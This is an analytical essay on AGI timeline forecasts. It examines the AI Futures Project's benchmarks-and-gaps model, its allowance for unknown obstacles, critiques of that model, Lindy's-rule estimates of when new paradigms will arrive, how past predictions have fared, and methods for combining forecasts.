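The method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as making code run faster. A program scores the results. People typically scored 0.66 after eight hours of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic treat a score of 1.5 as *saturation*, because they think the best human would average about that. An S-curve fitted to past best scores reaches 1.5 in 2026, but they adjusted this date by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation runs from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ends in November 2026.

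A system that saturates RE-Bench has worked only on short, automatically scored tasks, in which it usually changes about 250 lines of code. The forecasters therefore defined a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate separate them. Forecasters from the group FutureSearch used the same list. The table shows the median estimates.

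| Gap | What the system must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work with up to 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
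| Specialization | Do the exact work that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 copies per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other task difficulty gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the medians of skewed distributions don't add up to the median of the total. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the last gap runs from 1 to 30 months, so the mean is about 13 months although the median is 5.5. The simulation draws a length for every gap, adds the lengths together, and repeats this many times.

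The simulation then shortens the total, because AI should speed up its own development. Lifland expects algorithmic progress to be 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder exists. He and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computation, so AI as a whole would improve (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast. The simulation approaches this speed gradually as the system crosses the gaps. In the first version of the code, the speed rose too quickly. In their example, the algorithmic multiplier should have reached 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder but reached 3.06. This mistake made the median date about nine months too early.

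The original simulation gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch argues that if a software task takes a person six months, training an AI to do it can hardly take much less time, since researchers may need that long to produce examples or check the results.

### The gap for everything else

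The last gap makes up about 13% of Lifland's summed medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Lifland and Jurkovic explain it only as an allowance for unknown unknowns and give no reasons for their own figures. The reasons they print for FutureSearch's estimate of 14.7 months repeat some of the reasons for its feedback gap estimate word for word, which looks like an editing slip.

Schwarz offers a different reason. Software teams have to decide what to try first, divide up the work and combine the results, and he thinks AI agents may struggle with this. The worry is sensible, but this hurdle could have had its own row because it can be named. Instead, the 14.7 months have to cover both it and the hurdles nobody has named.

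Lifland's allowance for unknown obstacles is very short in calendar time, because the system reaches this last gap when AI research is already going at nearly full speed. Suppose every gap takes its median length, and algorithmic progress starts 17% above its 2024 rate, the middle of the range he and Jurkovic expected at saturation. The corrected formula then shortens the total from 42.5 months to about 26, and the last gap from 5.5 months to about six weeks. This assumes that AI will greatly help with an obstacle nobody has identified. An obstacle that stops AI from doing good research, such as poor judgement about which results to trust, could easily take the full 5.5 months or more to overcome.

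The simulation also assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, because whatever makes one gap hard probably makes the others hard too. If one gap is in the hardest tenth of its range, another has about a 47% chance of being in its own hardest tenth, compared with 10% if they were independent. This assumption is reasonable for the named gaps, and it gives the forecast a longer tail.

But the correlation means that if a named gap turns out easier than its median, the unlisted gap has only about a 1% chance of falling in its hardest tenth. The simulation therefore almost rules out the case in which a named problem goes well and something unlisted holds up the project. That case occurred in the tunnel, where the crew dug at full speed until it hit rock that no borehole had reached.

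To justify a figure for the last gap, a forecaster would want a record of how long the named gaps on earlier lists took and how much longer the whole project took. Planners of construction projects have such records, but nobody has one for AI capabilities. The history of this list is a weak substitute. The paper that introduced RE-Bench named four kinds of gap, and Lifland and Jurkovic added one for specialization and one for cost and speed. On Lifland's medians, the original four take 28.4 months and the two additions take 8.6, which increases the total by 30%. If another revision increased it by the same proportion, it would add 11 months, twice his allowance. One case proves very little, and the forecasters added cost and speed mainly because their target requires them, but even this crude method gives the figure some basis.

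Independent lists of obstacles would be better evidence, because a forecaster could count how many items appear on only one list. FutureSearch's forecasters started from the same list, so we can learn from their larger number how cautious they are, but not what the list is missing.

### Objections and replies

When *AI 2027* came out, one critic argued that lists of this kind have a bad record because people keep finding new gaps after systems close the old ones. Lifland agreed that forecasters should remember mistakes like the one about chess, but replied that for earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that solving them would fall far short of the goal. He has a point, since RE-Bench tasks are much more like an AI researcher's job than chess is. But the 2007 driving contest also closely resembled ordinary driving, and its winners were still many years from a useful taxi.

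The same critic noted that the list omits the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms. Lifland answered that a superhuman coder probably doesn't need this ability much, and that AI systems already have some of it. This is a good answer for his target, because the definition of a superhuman coder leaves the choice of research directions to people. But anyone who uses his date to estimate when AGI will arrive also has to account for this ability.

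A computational physicist who went through the code made a more detailed case against the model. The simulation uses the forecasters' own saturation dates instead of the S-curve for RE-Bench. The curve also depends on a ceiling of about 2.0 that the forecasters chose themselves. When the physicist let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off close to the scores that models already had. The speed-up formula also did badly when run backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put AI's contribution to algorithmic progress at between 3% and 30%. The physicist also saw no good way to check guesses about the gaps, because they concern a technology that doesn't exist yet.

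Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that they should perhaps drop RE-Bench from the method. They defended the ceiling, because people had already shown that much higher scores were possible. They also defended using judgement, arguing that a forecast should include every important factor, even one without data.

This defence works well for the last gap, because leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is surely too low. But the physicist is right that a simulation can make guesses look like measurements. Lifland accepted that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast, and in December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

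### What replaced the last gap

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 no longer has a list of gaps. It predicts when AI will become an *automated coder*, able to replace a company's entire coding staff, by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a threshold. The threshold therefore has to allow for everything that METR's tasks leave out. In comments that the AI Futures Project published with the model, a reader notes that Lifland's threshold is 125 years. In April, Lifland had required only ten years for a superhuman coder, which is a harder target. The increase is 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months if each takes four months. Kokotajlo was still unsure whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years.

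Most of the allowance for unknowns is now added after the model has run. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He moved his 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland bases this adjustment partly on experience. In April 2025 he instinctively moved his forecast from the model's December 2028 to 2030, and by that December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But the problems found in those months were mostly errors in the model, not new hurdles for AI. In May 2025 he corrected the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which moved its median by 15 months. About eight of those months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of further improvements to become harder to find. An allowance of six weeks for unlisted hurdles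 was too small to cover errors of this size. Lifland made a smaller adjustment to the new model because he and his colleagues had tested it more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the past decade. The two he found plausible were that AI systems can't keep learning on the job and that they need far more data than people do. In comments published by the AI Futures Project, he guessed that developers might have mostly solved continual learning by January 2029 or 2030. He kept the model's median but allowed for his doubts by widening the forecast in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

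METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33 and gives a similar date, with a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. This suggests that the extra detail isn't needed to produce a date in the early 2030s. But both models extend trends in computation and algorithms, so an obstacle that those trends don't reflect could make both wrong.

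Later in 2026, the AI Futures forecasters gave most weight to a new measure, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. He expected the uplift minus one to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, so an automated coder would be about 21 months away.

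Uplift should reflect some of the hurdles that a list leaves out. If AI systems are bad at working with colleagues, for example, engineers already lose time because of it, even if no benchmark measures this. But uplift can miss a hurdle when engineers do the difficult part themselves. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and engineers did the rest, they would be 20 times as fast, but the company would still need them. Current uplift is also very uncertain. A study by METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4.

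The forecasters still make some of the allowance for unknown obstacles by hand. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Lifland and Kokotajlo, thought it was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of unknown unknowns.

### Waiting for a new paradigm

An allowance of a few months makes sense for problems that engineers can solve with ordinary work. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus expect a bigger obstacle because they think AGI needs a new *paradigm*, a basic approach as different from today's language models as those are from what came before. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander accepts this premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion many people draw from it, that AGI must be far away.

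He asks how long it has been since the last breakthrough of the required size. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years earlier. By Lindy's rule, the chance of another such breakthrough within *t* years is *t*/(9 + *t*), which is one half when *t* is nine and one quarter when *t* is three. If AGI needs something as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and the chance reaches 25% after about five. So even someone who is sure that language models will never become AGI should give the missing paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. Many people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it about that soon.

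This is a good reply to anyone who treats "it needs a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying. But Lindy's rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon contribute to it.

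The long tail also suggests that Lifland's distribution for the last gap, the unlisted hurdles, was too narrow. It gives about a 1% chance that they take more than ten years at the 2024 rate. Under Lindy's rule, a new paradigm as big as the transformer has a 47% chance of taking more than ten years. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 20% chance that superhuman coding needs such a paradigm should therefore give about a 9% chance of a delay that long, before allowing for faster research.

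### Which breakthroughs count

The answer depends heavily on which past breakthrough the missing one has to match. The next table applies Lindy's rule to four landmarks from Astral Codex Ten's list.

| Latest breakthrough of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
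| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander goes no further back than deep learning because the brain is itself a network of neurons, and he thinks deep learning is a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. A sceptic who thinks the brain learns on quite different principles would choose an older landmark and forecast a much longer wait.

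People also choose landmarks in hindsight. The last four landmarks on the list came 43, seven, five and two years after the one before, but these shrinking gaps probably exaggerate how much breakthroughs are speeding up. People remember recent steps in more detail, so a list like this probably includes small recent ones and leaves out older ones of the same size. The importance of a new idea may also take years to become clear. The transformer began as a design for translating text, and the next paradigm could already exist in a paper that few people have read. In that case, the wait might be shorter than the rule suggests.

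The list includes one long wait that can be used to test the rule. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer was in 2026, so the rule would have given the same 25% chance of another breakthrough within three years. By Alexander's dates, the next breakthrough came 34 years later. The rule gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it. But the case shows that a field can go decades without a breakthrough while the forecast for the next few years looks fairly hopeful.

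### If one paradigm is not enough

Alexander's calculation estimates how long the next paradigm will take to arrive, but that paradigm may not supply what is still missing for AGI. In his list, deep learning led to language models, which developers then trained to be useful assistants and later to reason at length. If AGI has not yet arrived, anyone in 2010 who thought one more breakthrough would be enough was wrong.

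Lindy's rule extends neatly to several breakthroughs if they all arrive at the same unknown average rate. The chance of getting at least *k* of them within *t* years is

(*t*/(*a* + *t*))^*k*,

where *a* is the time since the last one. The chance of a second breakthrough in the period, given the first, is again *t*/(*a* + *t*). The second has less time left, but the arrival of the first is evidence that the field is moving quickly, and the two effects cancel out. With *a* at nine years, the results are as follows.

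| New paradigms needed | Chance within 3 years | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 3 years | 9 years |
| Two | 6% | 9 years | 22 years |
| Three | 2% | 15 years | 35 years |

Needing a second paradigm cuts the chance of early arrival to a quarter and more than doubles the median. If the two breakthroughs were independent, the chance of both within three years would be about 4%.

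A forecaster doesn't know how many paradigms AGI needs. If each new one has a 50% chance of being the last one needed, the formula simplifies to Lindy's rule with 18 years in place of nine, which gives a 25% chance of AGI within six years and a 50% chance within 18. If each has a one-in-three chance, the figure is 27 years. Alexander's early date therefore remains plausible under moderate doubt about whether one paradigm is enough, but further doubt makes the late dates much later.

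### Adoption and catching up

Someone also has to turn a new idea into a working system. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and a similar delay would push Alexander's 25% date from three years away to eight. He replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain as soon as they have a promising method.

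This is plausible if the new method runs well on today's chips and learns from data that companies already have. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might need so little computation that scaling would hardly matter. A method that learns from physical experience would be slower to adopt, because developers would first have to collect or simulate that experience.

Astral Codex Ten also makes the bolder claim that needing a new paradigm might cause almost no delay. Alexander argues that, in the past, new paradigms let researchers keep turning more computation into better results after an old approach had stopped doing so efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have no reason to risk trying something else. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, one of them will work, and progress will continue from the same point at the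 same speed. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the present trend, even if language models never become AGI.

This fits badly with Alexander's use of Lindy's rule. A median wait of nine years is far too long if companies already have the next paradigm among their unused proposals, but the pause could easily last years if the field still has to discover it. Alexander can say that nine years is only an upper bound, but he would need separate evidence for a pause of a few months, such as several proposals that already work at a small scale.

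Alexander's argument also depends on companies noticing when they need a new paradigm. Results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest they may not, because language models did badly on it for years while scaling still improved scores on most other benchmarks. But ARC-AGI-1 scores rose quickly once models learned to reason before answering, which supports his view that progress can be fast after somebody finds the right method.

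A new paradigm might also start below the level the old one reached. Reasoning models avoided this because developers built them on existing language models. A system with a completely different learning algorithm might have to learn language, programming and general knowledge again, and could be worse than its predecessors for some time. Companies would then have to keep funding it while the older models earned more money. Alexander's argument is stronger the more a new paradigm can reuse from language models, and the sceptics who expect the longest delays are mostly those who think it can reuse very little.

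## How past forecasts have done, and how the methods are combined

Nobody can yet check whether a missing paradigm would delay AGI by months or decades. But people have been predicting the arrival of AI since 1950, and enough time has passed to check many of their smaller predictions.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

The best-known study of early forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the 95 dates don't all refer to the same level of AI.

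The predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. The most striking pattern was a cluster about 20 years after the prediction was made. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs. They also tested the joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

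The conclusion about experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) shows that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Both authors accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions made since 2000 by profession, the groups differed a lot. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so this doesn't show who was right.

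The cluster survived the correction in every group but the last. The repeated forecast is suspicious but not absurd. Forecasters may be picking a date close enough to be exciting and too far off to embarrass them. But somebody who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should say "20 years" every year until it arrives. On that view, there was only a 14% chance that AGI would still not have arrived by 2012, 56 years after the Dartmouth workshop.

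### *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues made specific predictions in *AI 2027* partly so that they could check them. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

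The overall figure of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each of the 15 individual predictions counts equally instead, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computation. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, or at 66% of the pace shown on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Coding uplift got a poor grade mainly because the forecasters had overestimated it at the start. As they explained in replies to readers of the AI Futures Project, their estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as their earlier estimate for early 2025, although uplift had clearly risen in between.

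By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. It also recorded clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

The forecasters convert the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. The forecasters then move the date to mid-2028 because they expect computation and staff to grow more slowly. However, this method assumes that coding becomes fully automatic at the same point on the measured curves as in the scenario. An unlisted obstacle could lie just before that point without having affected any grade so far.

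The same gap appears in checks of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Even if all the supporting predictions proved correct, that would not show whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

### Experts and benchmarks

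The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of forecasting political questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups expected far more progress in carbon dioxide capture than engineers achieved, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

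Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast but showed no advantage over extending the trend. This is good evidence for extrapolation over a few years, though FRI notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which such rules do well.

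FRI has since set up a standing panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

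The panel made a similar mistake with METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when a new survey opened in April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 in May. The same experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. They therefore expected the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours to take eight months, and the rise from 3.4 to eight, which is about the same proportional increase, to take at least three years. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours by about the end of October 2026.

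People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
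| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected general AI by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. A good record on such predictions is therefore little help in deciding whose date for general AI to believe, because people who agree about every score can still disagree about how much work will remain after the tests are passed.

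### Passing a test and what it implies

The record only partly supports the common view that forecasters underrate how soon AI will pass a test and overrate what passing it implies. FRI's experts made the first mistake, and chess and the early ARC-AGI puzzles are examples of the second. But respondents to the 2025 survey were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and an Open Philanthropy review of an AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, found no overall bias in either direction.

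Revenue contradicts the second half most directly, since even enthusiasts expected only about half of what customers ended up paying. A forecaster who reviewed their own survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual mistake. But revenue is a loose measure because a product can be worth billions without being able to do nearly every cognitive task, so high revenue doesn't show that passing the tests meant as much as people thought. Coding uplift is a closer measure, and it fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027* even though time horizons grew about as fast as the forecast's model predicted.

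Only some forecasters, on some measures, have underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated usefulness. Raising every benchmark forecast in the 2025 survey and cutting every forecast of usefulness would have made the forecasts for both SWE-bench Verified and revenue less accurate.

### Why nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet

A prediction that names a single year can fail, as Moravec's did in 2010, but a probability distribution is harder to fault. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date and another gives 2%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the second gave a 98% chance to what happened and the first gave 80%, a ratio of only about 1.2. A reader who had trusted both equally should now put 55% on the second being the better guide. Forecasts are also hard to judge because AGI will arrive only once, and people may disagree about whether it has.

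Confident forecasts of early dates can be checked first. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* restates this as a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance. In FRI's tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive keep changing. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, according to Forethought. In the surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the expected wait shrank by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Wiblin (2026) says forecasts shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year.

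A forecaster who never changed her mind would be ignoring the evidence, though critics sometimes treat each change as an admission of error. Her median date can also move when she has learned almost nothing. If she says "20 years" every year, it moves one year later each time. New data can also make her less certain. The AI Futures Project points out that if AI progress looks slower than expected, the probability spreads over more distant years.

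Revisions in a predictable direction would be a better sign of error. If forecasters could have known that the Metaculus figure would keep falling, they should have lowered it immediately. It fell by 45 years in five years, which suggests that they reacted too slowly, though a few large surprises could also have caused the fall.

### The current spread

The main current forecasts have different targets and conditions, so their medians are not answers to one question.

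| Forecaster | Target | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
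| FRI superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| FRI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

The first date, for AI that can replace a company's coding staff, comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029. Lifland's had been early 2032, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both dates moved slightly earlier in August, when the forecasters also clarified that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, AGI could arrive later without making their forecasts wrong.

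The Metaculus date is from the site's list of questions in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lenient because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The people who answer also seem unusually interested in AI.

FRI's demanding target is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the 2050 date applies only if they do. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 removes this condition and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by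 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows that quoting "2050" without the condition makes the forecast several years too early.

### Mixing two forecasts

A forecaster who trusts neither a trend nor a base rate completely can combine them in a *mixture*, which is a weighted average of the probabilities. Suppose the trend gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and the base rate gives 6%, as Davidson's method does with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and no AGI by the end of 2025. With equal weights, the mixture gives

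0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 6% = 33%.

Averaging the medians in the same way would be a mistake. Suppose the trend forecast has a constant yearly chance and an average wait of 12 years, which gives the 60%. Its median is about eight years after 2025. The base-rate forecast gives a chance of m/(168 + m) within m years, so its median is 168 years. The average of the two medians is 88 years, or 2113. But the mixture reaches 50% after about 25 years, in 2050, because the chance of arrival by then is nearly 90% under the trend forecast and 13% under the base rate. The early dates in the mixture come almost entirely from the trend and the late ones from the base rate.

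The weights should change as time passes. The chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2036 is 40% under the trend forecast and 94% under the base rate. If it hasn't arrived by then, the weight on the trend should fall from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.94), or 30%.

Bayes' rule is another way to combine the same two kinds of evidence. It starts with the base rate and updates it on recent progress, whereas a mixture treats the two as rival forecasts. In the earlier example, progress that was 20 times as likely if AGI was near raised the same 6% to 57%, compared with 33% from the mixture. Bayes' rule seems the better choice for Davidson's figure, which he meant only as a prior. A mixture makes more sense when the forecaster suspects, as Erdil did, that the trend measures the wrong thing altogether.

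The AI Futures Project uses a mixture of three trends to predict when an automated coder will arrive. It extrapolates coding uplift, METR's time horizon, and the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three trends gave very similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same model of how computation and algorithms improve. An error in that model would shift all three results together. The same people also chose the inputs for each method. They tried to do so before looking at the results, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland, however, saw the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

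### Broad timelines

Ord thinks the right response to disagreement among so many informed people is a broad distribution over arrival dates, rather than a short or long timeline. He argues in the Forethought essay that anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that hardly any of these people see more clearly than she does. Most of them have broad distributions too. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which overlapped considerably despite their different medians, would be a reasonable choice. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier, as someone who believed the mixture would have hoped.

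Ord's own interval, from 3 to 100 years, is too wide for planning around a single date. Even Kokotajlo's narrower distribution gives a 28% chance of AGI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Under that distribution, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord recommends extra preparation for an early date, when people will be least ready, alongside work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field.

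A broad forecast can discard evidence. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. If someone else has good reasons for 50%, and it arrives in that time, Ord's caution will have made him less accurate. An equal mixture of published forecasts includes those that events have already made less plausible, such as Cotra's growth rate for algorithms or the Wharton curve that levelled off at three hours. Mixing dates for different milestones, such as one for an automated coder and FRI's for AGI, gives a wide range even if every forecaster agrees about the future.

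Ord's argument works best against people who are sure of one method but can't say why equally informed colleagues reject it. It is weaker where a method's predictions have come true and its rivals' have failed. So far, this has happened mostly with predictions one or two years ahead, so it justifies narrowing a forecast of next year's time horizon much more than a forecast of AGI.

Doubt about a model should move a forecaster towards whatever she would believe without it. Cotra gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. Someone who would otherwise have said 30%, and who gave that estimate and Cotra's equal weight, should have said 19%. If Cotra's figure had been 60%, the same weighting would have given 45%. Some people instead treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that AGI is far away. In his retrospective on Cotra's model, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls this the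 "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Critics noticed that her forecast could be wrong and carried on as if nothing unusual would happen, but as far as anyone can tell, the forecast was too late.
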